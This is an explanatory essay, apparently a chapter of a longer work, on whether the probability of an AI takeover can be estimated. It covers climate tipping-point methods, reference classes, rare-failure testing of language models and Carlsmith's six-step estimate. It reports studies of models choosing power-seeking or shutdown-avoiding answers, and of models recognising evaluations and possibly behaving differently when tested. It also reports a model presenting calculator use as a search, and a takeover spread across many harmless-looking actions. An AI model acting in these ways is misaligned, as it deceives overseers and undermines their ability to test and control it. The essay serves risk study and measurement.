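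The estimate relies on critical slowing down. A marble nudged from the bottom of a steep bowl returns quickly, but it takes longer as the bowl flattens. Let κ be the rate of return. Under steady random nudges, the variance of the marble's position is proportional to 1/κ, and the correlation between positions a time *t* apart is exp(−κ*t*). Both rise as κ falls. In the simplest model of a tipping point, κ² is proportional to the remaining distance to that point. If conditions change at a constant speed, κ² falls in a straight line, and extending the line to zero gives the date of collapse.

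Small errors in κ have a large effect on the date. Suppose κ has fallen from 1 to 0.7 over a century. Then κ² has fallen from 1 to 0.49, and the line reaches zero after another 96 years. If the present value of κ is really 0.6, the line reaches zero after 56 years, and if it is 0.8, after 178 years.

The data make such errors likely. The World Climate Research Programme notes that continuous monitoring of the circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen used sea-surface temperatures since 1870 as a stand-in. Ships took few measurements in the early decades, and the methods used to fill the gaps can change the record's variance and correlation even when the ocean has not changed.

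Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, examined these problems and the assumptions behind the straight line. Using different temperature stand-ins and datasets, they got tipping dates from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that the method cannot give a reliable date even if the circulation is approaching a tipping point.

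Later work has added to the doubts. The circulation may weaken in stages, as sinking stops in one region and then another. Lohmann (2025), in *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse*, modelled two such regions and found that the system follows the simple formula only when it is very close to each tipping point. The warning signs are therefore of little use for predicting whether a collapse will be partial or full, or when it will come. The speed of warming may also matter more than the total, according to research covered in Live Science's *The pace of climate change matters more than overall heat*. If so, there is no fixed threshold, and extending a straight line cannot show how far away a collapse is.

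In June 2026, 61 experts met to discuss the Atlantic Ocean circulation. *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports broad agreement that the circulation will weaken as the planet warms, and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose". The experts disagreed about whether it has already weakened since about 1850, whether sea-surface temperatures are a reliable proxy for its strength, and whether realistic warming could push it past a tipping point. A collapse may still be likely or unlikely, because the criticisms of early warnings only remove one way of estimating when it would happen.

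### Likelihood, confidence and storylines

In such cases the IPCC uses likelihood terms that stand for ranges of probability. "Very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. It also uses confidence terms, from "very low" to "very high", to describe how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The 2021 report, for example, judged climate sensitivity very likely to lie between 2 and 5 °C, with high confidence in the lower end and medium confidence in the upper.

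The confidence and likelihood scales are easy to confuse. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), a trial of AI help in writing a climate assessment, gives "low confidence" to the timing of a collapse of the Atlantic circulation. This means that the evidence about the timing is weak, not that a collapse is improbable. The IPCC's 2019 report on the oceans called a collapse this century very unlikely, with medium confidence, but its 2021 report gave no likelihood and expressed only medium confidence that an abrupt collapse would not happen before 2100.

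When experts cannot agree on a probability, the IPCC sometimes describes a storyline, a physically consistent sequence of events that leads to a severe outcome. For very high emissions, its 2021 report gave a likely sea-level rise of about 0.6 to 1.0 metres by 2100. The report also described how floating ice shelves could break up early and expose unstable ice behind them, bringing the rise close to two metres. The IPCC had low confidence in this outcome but could not rule it out. A city can use the storyline to check whether its flood barrier would survive a two-metre rise, but it would need at least a rough probability to compare that danger with an earthquake.

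Readers often misunderstand even the terms that the IPCC defines. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and two colleagues asked American volunteers what probabilities they thought sentences from the IPCC were meant to convey. The answers were much closer to 50% than the official definitions, even when readers had a table of those definitions. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. A larger study in 24 countries, published in 2014, found the same pattern. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean 30% will think a catastrophe at least three times as probable as the IPCC intended.

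### Evidence that an AI takeover lacks

Climate scientists can still use physics where their statistics fail. Dry air warms by about 10 °C for every kilometre it sinks, in an ordinary summer as well as in June 2021, and conservation of energy limits how fast the oceans can warm. No known law limits how quickly AI systems gain abilities or determines whether a more capable system will accept human control.

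Researchers can also use past climates as a check, although the evidence needs interpretation. justdean, in *Climate Sensitivity*, compares two recent estimates of climate sensitivity based on the last ice age. James Hansen and colleagues got 4.8 ± 1.2 °C, while another team, which corrected for the uneven geographical pattern of warming, got a range of 2.1 to 4.1 °C. MacGilchrist and colleagues report that the evidence for complete Atlantic collapses in the distant past is weaker than once thought. Further work can clarify the physical record in both cases, but there is no record of earlier AI takeovers to reinterpret.

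Researchers can also continually check climate models against observed weather, and reject a model that gets ordinary seasons wrong before anyone relies on its extremes. They can test AI systems on ordinary tasks too, but a future system with a real opportunity to take control may behave differently from the systems they tested. Climate models must also extrapolate from ordinary summers to extremes like the summer of 2021, but the same equations of motion and heat apply to both.

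## Which past events are comparable to an AI takeover?

No AI takeover has happened, so some analysts count events that resemble one. They choose a reference class, the set of past cases they treat as comparable, and look up its base rate, which is how often the event occurred within that class. About half of all species of large animals died out after humans arrived, while no invention has wiped out humanity. An advanced AI system could count as a more capable newcomer or as an invention, so the base rate of extinction could be about 50% or zero.

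### One event, many classes

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem, and the English logician John Venn described it in the 19th century. In his invented example, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both statistics can be true, but they don't settle whether he should go. In the 20th century, Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics, which for Smith would be Englishmen with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira. No AI takeover has happened, so the narrowest class is empty. Analysts have to use a wider one, and Reichenbach's advice doesn't help them choose which.

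Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises when probability is defined as frequency and also under versions of the other main interpretations, including the subjective one. Someone whose beliefs only have to be coherent can give Smith any chance of recovery. She avoids the problem, but her number doesn't help him decide whether to sail. If she follows Ramsey's advice and matches her belief to a proportion, she has to decide which proportion. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. A doctor who treats a patient's probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which objective considerations should shape it.

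### Counting years without a takeover

The simplest reference class for an AI takeover is the past years of AI research. By most accounts, the field began at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and the 70 years since then have passed without a takeover. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 10/81, or 12%, of at least one takeover in the next decade. Someone might instead count only from late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, on the grounds that earlier systems were too weak to matter. That leaves 4 years without a takeover and gives a chance of 10/15, or 67%.

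Neither figure is evidence about AI, because the calculation uses no fact about AI except the start date. The rule gives the same 12% to anything else that has not happened since 1956, however implausible. Applied to nine rival takeovers, of which at most one could succeed, it gives a combined probability of 111%. The early years are also poor trials. No computer could have taken over in 1960, so the absence of a takeover that year is no evidence about the systems of 2026. Starting in 2022 removes such years, but the result then depends almost entirely on Laplace's prior, which gives a 91% chance of a takeover in the first ten years.

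Davidson (2021) encountered this problem in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* when forecasting artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human. Laplace's rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. Moving the start date to 1800 lowered this to 7%, and moving it to 2000 raised it to 43%. Counting each researcher's year of work as a separate trial gave 71%.

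Like the adjusted priors for nuclear war, Davidson's remedy lowers the first-year probability. He set it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. If that probability is 1/*N* and *n* years have passed without an event, the chance of at least one in the next *m* years is *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1). The table applies this formula to a takeover in the next decade. Davidson chose his range for AGI, not for a takeover, so the lower rows are only illustrations.

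| First-year probability | Counting from 1956 | Counting from late 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 12% | 67% |
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 3.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1.0% |

When the first-year probability is low, the start date hardly matters, but only because the answer depends almost entirely on the prior. Davidson based his range on reference classes, so the problem of choosing comparable events returns. One class was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He listed 11 examples, with a median completion time of 75 years. He called all of his arguments from reference classes fairly weak. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that AGI has no clear-cut "first trial".

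### Species, conquerors and inventions

Arguments about AI risk most often draw a comparison with humanity's effect on other animals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate could likewise come to depend on smarter machines. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, turned this comparison into base rates. Half of megafauna (large animal) species went extinct shortly after humans arrived. But other great apes are intelligent too, and he knew of no extinctions they had caused. Dividing that half by the eight great ape species gives about 6% per intelligent newcomer, and dividing it by the roughly 450 primate species gives 0.1%.

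All three figures rest on one event, the spread of humans across the world. Humans killed off many species, but those extinctions count as one case, like the three meltdowns that one tsunami caused at Fukushima. An AI takeover may also have different causes, since hunting and imported disease did much of the damage to animals. And people build and train AI systems, an influence that mammoths never had over humans.

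Other human species that lived alongside ours might be a closer comparison, as a reader suggested in the online discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*. Freitas-Groff replied that, of about 18 species in the genus *Homo*, perhaps one, the Neanderthals, had died out because of *Homo sapiens*, which is again about 6%. He thought climate change explained most of the other extinctions, and he did not count species that had interbred with ours. Assuming that a more capable successor caused every one of these extinctions would put the figure close to 100%.

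Extinction is also the wrong outcome to count for a takeover, because a species can survive and still lose control, as gorillas have lost control of their forests. Freitas-Groff therefore separately estimated the share of humanity's resources that AI would control, with averages of about 16% to 26%. These are not probabilities of a takeover either, because AI systems could manage much of the economy while still following people's instructions.

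Conquests are closer to a takeover in this respect. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro brought down the Inca Empire after arriving with even fewer. People who consider an AI takeover plausible cite these cases to show that a small force can win without being more powerful than everyone else combined. Most of Cortés's army was made up of local allies, and an AI system might likewise work through people.

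The conquerors also had help from smallpox, which killed much of the local population. And these examples are famous because they succeeded. Pánfilo de Narváez led several hundred men into Florida in 1528, and almost all of them died. Japan faced far stronger Western navies in the 1850s and kept its independence. To estimate a base rate, researchers would have to count such failures and agree on how to judge which side was superior. Without that, the conquests show that a small force can take over an empire, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

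The Industrial Revolution suggests that a technology can change how almost everyone lives within a few generations. It is poor evidence about losing control, because the power went to the people who owned the machines. Freitas-Groff also applied the Jeffreys prior to inventions that had seemed threatening, to estimate the chance that the next one causes extinction. A list of seven harmless inventions gives 6.3% and a list of 81 gives 0.6%, close to the two ends of his range. The estimate depends on whether the analyst counts broad categories of invention or individual inventions, just as an estimate from Laplace's rule depends on the length of a trial.

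Past disasters give a base rate for mass death from any cause. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by Steinhardt, counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event starting each year. For events that killed at least 10%, the annual rate is 0.2%. That corresponds to only about one event in five centuries, so the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.005% to 1.1%. Industrial accidents have killed far fewer people than either threshold. The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, one of the worst, killed thousands. Unlike a gas leak, an AI system that was trying to take over could respond to attempts to stop it, so Freitas-Groff expects accident rates to understate the danger.

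Sceptics prefer a different class, the failed predictions that some new technology would end the world. *On AI Doom* accepts that today's fears would deserve little attention if every generation had held similar ones for equally good reasons, but questions whether earlier generations did. The class includes the fear that a particle accelerator would destroy the Earth and the worry during the Second World War that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could check both against known physics, but fears about AI are harder to check. By Laplace's rule, even 20 failed predictions would leave a 1/22, or 4.5%, chance that the next one comes true. And if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be left to add it to the list, although Thomas would still count our survival as evidence.

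A related objection looks at the track record of similar arguments instead of similar events. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* reports that people often find no specific flaw in a case for AI risk but distrust it because it is abstract and needs several things to be true at once, and "arguments in that class are fairly often wrong in unexpected ways". That is a fair reason for caution, but arguments that people will keep control of far more capable systems can be just as abstract. Experts have also been wrong when offering reassurance, as when they underestimated the yield of the Castle Bravo test.

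### Is an AI takeover too unusual to compare?

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, thinks that even events that look unique fit several classes. His example is Grexit, the possibility that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left by 2015, but a forecaster could treat it as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. He says the same of the collapse of the Soviet Union and the Arab Spring.

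In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) quote the Grexit example and reply that extinction by AI is far more unusual than any of these events. They note that an insurer's estimate of a driver's accident risk might vary by 20% depending on which past drivers it uses, while in geopolitics the choice of comparison is much less clear. For AI, they reject comparisons with displaced species, the Industrial Revolution and mass-death accidents, because they think none of these bears on the two main uncertainties: whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it. They accept that history offers qualitative lessons, and they do not object to forecasting as an academic exercise. But they worry that governments might restrict people's freedom, for example by limiting the open release of AI models,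 based on numbers that nobody can justify to those affected.

Their argument is weaker on whether AI will become more capable than on whether people will lose control of it. Researchers can measure what AI systems can do and how fast they improve, so they don't need comparisons with mammoths to judge whether more capable systems are coming. For loss of control, choosing a class of past events often means assuming the answer. People who compare AI to an invading species assume that it will pursue its own ends without regard for people, while those who compare it to earlier inventions assume that it will remain a tool.

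Forecasters reply that a government still has to decide. Escalation to nuclear war has no clear reference class either, and a government that ignores a danger is relying on its own judgement that the danger is small. The doubt about unique events is old, and Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who held it. Freitas-Groff adds that, according to research on judgement, it is better to start from past cases even when the comparison feels wrong, and that the best forecasters usually begin with a base rate and adjust it.

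That research gives limited support here, because it mostly concerns questions whose answers became known. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) say that their forecasting programme required questions that would be settled quickly, and that assessing extreme risks was never its goal. A habit that helps people forecast Grexit may not help them forecast an event without close precedents.

### Does averaging across classes help?

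Critics call the exchange of rival comparisons "reference class tennis". One way to end the game is to use every class and take an average, as Freitas-Groff did. The table gives his results for extinction within 50 years. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, while the geometric mean multiplies the values together and takes a root. (He applied it to odds, which makes little difference when probabilities are small.)

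| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Species displaced by a more capable one | 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Earlier threatening inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Incidents with current AI systems | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Overall, with his weights | 3.75% | 0.03% |

The two overall figures come from the same data but differ by a factor of more than 100. Very low values sharply reduce a geometric mean but barely affect an arithmetic mean, which depends mostly on the highest values. If one class gives 10% and another gives 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% and the geometric mean is 0.1%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced zeros with the next-lowest value. This replacement is why the geometric mean is larger than the arithmetic mean for AI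 incidents.

The share of cars that manufacturers recall and the share of megafauna that died out are different quantities, so averaging them is unlike averaging many people's guesses of the number of beans in a jar, where everyone is estimating the same quantity and the errors partly cancel. With equal weight, the five classes have an arithmetic mean of 2.6%. Adding two more classes with rates near zero would lower it to 1.9%, even if those two contained no information about AI. Freitas-Groff guards against this by giving less weight to overlapping or implausible classes, but he has to set those weights by judgement.

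Davidson's method starts with weights on several models and shifts them towards the models that best predicted what happened. Experience will not correct these weights quickly. If AI carries a 6.7% risk of extinction over 50 years, the chance of 50 years without an extinction is still 93%, so surviving that long would favour the lowest rate in the table over the highest by only 1.07 to 1.

The arithmetic mean is justified for someone who thinks that one of the classes is right but doesn't know which. The laws of probability then require multiplying each rate by the probability that its class is right and adding the results. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that premise. An analyst who accepts it and uses a rate of 6.7% for the species comparison can put the total below 0.1% only by giving that comparison less than a 1.5% chance of being the right one. If the right rate is the undivided 50%,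 the chance has to be below 0.2%.

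## What can testing reveal about rare failures of AI systems?

Developers can test AI systems directly instead of comparing AI to an invading species or a past invention, which would require arguing that the cases are alike. Before releasing a language model, they send it hundreds or thousands of test queries and count the harmful answers, but the public may send it billions of queries after release.

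### The scale gap

Suppose a developer sends a model 1,000 test queries and sees no harmful answers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean three million harmful answers in a billion queries.

| Test queries without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 30,000 |
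| 10 million | 0.00003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per query has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in 1,000 tests, but would happen about 1,000 times in a billion queries.

Measuring a rate takes even more queries than setting a limit on it. If each of *n* queries fails with a small probability *p*, the standard error of the estimated rate is about 1/√(*np*) times the rate. A standard error of 10% of the rate therefore requires about 100 observed failures. For a failure with a probability of one in a billion, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of model runs needed at about 100 billion.

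### Forecasting the worst query

A query that gets a harmless answer the first time may get a harmful one on the thousandth attempt, because language models choose their words partly at random. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this to learn more from each test query. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour in question. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so they forecast how high these will go once a model is in wide use. The forecast applies extreme-value theory in four steps:

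1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p*.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/*n*. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries.

If the line is straight, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −ln *p* for the worst query by the same factor. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a *p* of 0.01% and the worst of 1,000 has a *p* of 0.1%. Then −ln *p* falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Applying that factor six more times gives 1.2 for a billion queries, or a *p* of 29%. The table shows how this result changes if *p* for the worst of 1,000 queries is half or twice as large.

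| Worst of 1,000 queries | Forecast for 100,000 | Forecast for 10 million | Forecast for a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.6% | 3% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 11% | 29% |
| 0.2% | 6% | 28% | 56% |

Jones and her or his co-authors would have to run the billion queries to find out which row was right.

 

The method was tested on four Anthropic models with requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, the share was 72%. The average error was a factor of 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so the forecasts outside the tenfold range must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, however, and the average error was less than two percentage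 points. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, compared with 72% for a log-normal curve fitted to all the queries.

These experiments mostly measured the probability of one fixed wording of a harmful answer, which researchers can calculate without sampling. In another set of experiments, closer to the concern about takeover, Jones and colleagues gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions, then asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. The forecasts for the worst instructions were off by an average of 5 percentage points overall, but by 14 points when no instructions in the test set had made the harmful choice more likely than not, which is when a forecast matters most. The researchers caution that answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

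They also list more general limits. A forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which queries happened to be in the test set, and it has no uncertainty range. They never forecast for more than a thousand times the number of queries they had tested, because checking a forecast for billions would cost too much. They expect that longer forecasts would need "only slightly more extrapolation", but the table above shows how quickly a small error can grow. They also assume that people will keep sending the same kinds of queries, although attackers adapt.

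### Making rare outputs common

For realistic answers, which can express the same harmful content in many ways, estimating the elicitation probability takes a great deal of sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by Rico Angell and colleagues, reduces the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that refuses less often, sample answers from that version, and correct for the change. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* under the original model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the unsafe one, the estimate from *k* answers is

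(1/*k*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the harmful answers.

Suppose harmful answers have a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the unsafe version. In 500 answers, the original would probably produce none, while the unsafe version would produce about 50. If each of the 50 is a thousand times less likely under the original, each gets a weight of 0.001. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives an estimate of 1 in 10,000. In practice the weights vary, and a few large ones can make the estimate unreliable. In tests on small open models, the method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

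The same experiments show that testing only one answer per request can miss many failures. Angell and his co-authors sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When each model gave one answer, choosing the most likely word at every step, between 0.3% and 17% of the requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. When each model gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, between 18% and 99.5% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Another language model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

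Small changes in wording can also change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get round any safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million in the original wording and 28% in the worst rewording.

They then split the 7,725 rewritten requests at random and used 30% to forecast results for the other 70%. If *F*(τ) is the share of test requests with a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds τ is 1 − *F*(τ)ⁿ. The forecasts closely matched the results. But this was an easy test, because a random split puts versions of almost every original request in both groups, and the forecasts covered a group only a little more than twice the size of the one they were based on.

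### Failures too rare to find

Importance sampling works only if the altered model or the altered mix of queries produces the failure. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, wanted a method that works even when nobody can find an example of the failure. They studied the chance that a random input makes a small model produce a particular word or word fragment, in cases where the true probability was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They ran more than four billion random inputs through each model to establish the true probabilities, but limited the methods they were comparing to about 65,000 runs.

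One alternative to searching for inputs that produce a rare output is to record the model's internal state on each run just before it chooses a word. The method splits each state into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real states into over four billion artificial ones. The estimated probability is the share of these that would produce the target word, so the method can give a probability for an output that never appeared in any run.

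The method beat ordinary sampling but did worse than importance sampling, partly because it treats uncorrelated parts as independent, which they may not be. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that the method tends to overestimate rare events, while searches for the rarest outputs often find nothing and return an estimate of zero. The paper points out that the better choice depends on which error does more harm. For a catastrophe, overestimating the probability is usually safer than underestimating it.

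Yang and his co-authors have since estimated even smaller probabilities. They train the altered model to produce the failure more often, without needing an example of the failure to start from. For events with probabilities below one in ten million, 95% of their estimates on the model GPT-2 were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, using 128 samples each after training. They could check this only because their events were simple, such as the appearance of a rare word, and they could calculate the probabilities another way. If a failure can happen by several routes and the altered model takes only one, the estimate leaves out the others, just as a fault tree leaves out any cause the engineer forgets. The usual warning signs may not reveal the omission.

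### When the model or its use changes

A failure rate applies only to the model and mix of queries for which it was estimated. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often 12 models give excessively long answers to randomly generated prompts. Their estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, and they advise against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

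OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble actual use by replaying recent conversations. Its researchers remove the old model's last answer, have the new model write a replacement, and count how often it misbehaves. This gives a forecast that they can compare with the new model's behaviour after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases.

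*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Overall, the forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue, although they did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate later observed was 35.2, mainly because the simulation did not fully match the real product.

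Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, so tests of the previous model could not have measured it. Replaying past conversations through GPT-5.1 would have revealed it before release, but only because it was fairly common. Replaying cannot reliably measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

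Old conversations also leave out anything people will do only with a more capable model. This gap matters most when estimating the risk of an AI takeover. If a model lacks the ability to take over, its clean test record is as little evidence about its successors as the absence of a takeover in 1960 is about the systems of 2026.

### When the model recognises the test

Even a fixed model may behave differently in tests than in real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behaviour came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that leading models can often recognise an evaluation.

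Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and always behaves well when it does. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 100 of them provide evidence about its behaviour elsewhere, and the upper limit on its failure rate there rises from 0.03% to 3%. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit on that rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one leading model was misaligned because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

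A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" above 1%, and another by Knecht and colleagues in which models' remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did. This is good evidence that many current models do not behave very differently when they notice a test. But these results also come from experiments, and a model that recognised both of the conditions being compared as tests would show no gap.

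Replayed conversations largely avoid the problem, since GPT-5.2 labelled them as tests about as often as it did real conversations. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model a chance to seize control of anything, and tests that do are easier to recognise. In the alignment tests that Williams and his co-authors examined, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 1% to 27% of cases, compared with 0.018% in real use.

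Wu and Hilton suggest that researchers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to include, with some tiny probability, anything the model might receive in use. They could then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action without having to find an input that triggers it. This would require methods far beyond the present ones, which have worked on single-word outputs from small models, and a definition of catastrophic action strict enough that a harmless model would never satisfy it by accident.

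### When harm builds up over many interactions

Most of these methods evaluate one answer at a time, so they could miss a takeover made up of thousands of actions, such as gaining access to an account or moving money, that each look acceptable alone. Yang and colleagues designed their method for long sequences of actions, but the longest outputs in their tests were 50 tokens, or a few dozen words. Longer sequences make importance sampling harder because the weight of a sequence is a product of one ratio per token, so small mismatches multiply.

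Calculations of risk at scale also assume that failures are independent. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) lists dependence between interactions, drift over time and errors in judging the outcome among the uncertainties that an assessment has to cover. Copies of a model are so alike that a common cause could affect all of them.

A million copies of an AI system might each have a one in a million chance of a serious failure on any day. If the failures are independent, about one copy will fail each day, and people will notice and respond. If the failures all depend on a shared trigger, such as a software update or a news story that every copy reads, there will almost certainly be none for years, and then a million at once. Tests that run one copy at a time would give the same failure rate in both cases.

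## Can an AI catastrophe be split into steps with known probabilities?

Tests of an AI system cover only part of what a takeover would involve. Someone would also have to deploy a dangerous system, and people would have to fail to stop it. Analysts can write such a sequence as a chain of conditions and estimate each one separately. For three conditions, the laws of probability give

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

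Engineers also multiply probabilities along an event tree, but they often have failure records for the parts. For AI, most of the probabilities are judgements, and modest differences between them compound. Six steps at 80% each give an overall probability of 0.8⁶, or 26%, while six steps at 60% give 5%.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known calculation of this kind. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) estimates the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause a catastrophe by 2070. It considers systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy, that make plans, and that understand what they could gain from power over people. Each probability in the table assumes that all the earlier steps have happened.

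| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
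| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The last row is a value judgement about whether losing power would destroy humanity's long-term potential, so the probability of a takeover is the 5.4% in the row above it.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He expected a completely safe system to be hard to build, but thought developers might get acceptable behaviour by limiting what a system can do. He also thought tests would expose many problems unless the system hid them. If a disaster caused a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, he thought the world might respond before it turned into a permanent loss of control.

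In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the steps. Fairly small increases in the first five probabilities, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, are enough to give 10.4%. He had already warned that the total was unstable. Low and high guesses for the steps gave totals from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. A reader in 2026 who treats the first step as certain and keeps the original probabilities for the others gets 7.9%.

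### Does multiplying make the answer too low?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, calls a common misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. In his example, the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance in August 2015 of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%. Once Trump had passed four of them, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%. Silver's estimates for the later stages did not account for the fact that a candidate who has passed four uncertain stages is probably stronger than people thought. Trump's victory alone does not prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen.

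The same mistake can cause a large error for AI. Suppose advanced systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If they are hard to control, each of six steps towards a takeover has a 90% chance, and if they are easy to control, each has a 30% chance. Considered alone, each step has a 60% chance, and multiplying the six together gives about 5%. The true probability of all six happening is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.3⁶, or about 27%. The probability of each step, given that the earlier ones have happened, rises from 60% to 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, because each step that happens is further evidence that control is hard.

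Carlsmith did state his probabilities conditionally, and he listed the difficulty of imagining the earlier steps as a possible source of bias. Some steps may also make later ones less likely. For example, a trillion-dollar disaster would show that the systems are dangerous, but it would also give governments a reason to shut them down.

Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid probabilities close to 100%, so adding steps lowers the product. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% cannot get a total above 53% with six steps, or 35% with ten. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote his argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. The check is weak, because he was used to thinking in six steps by then and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

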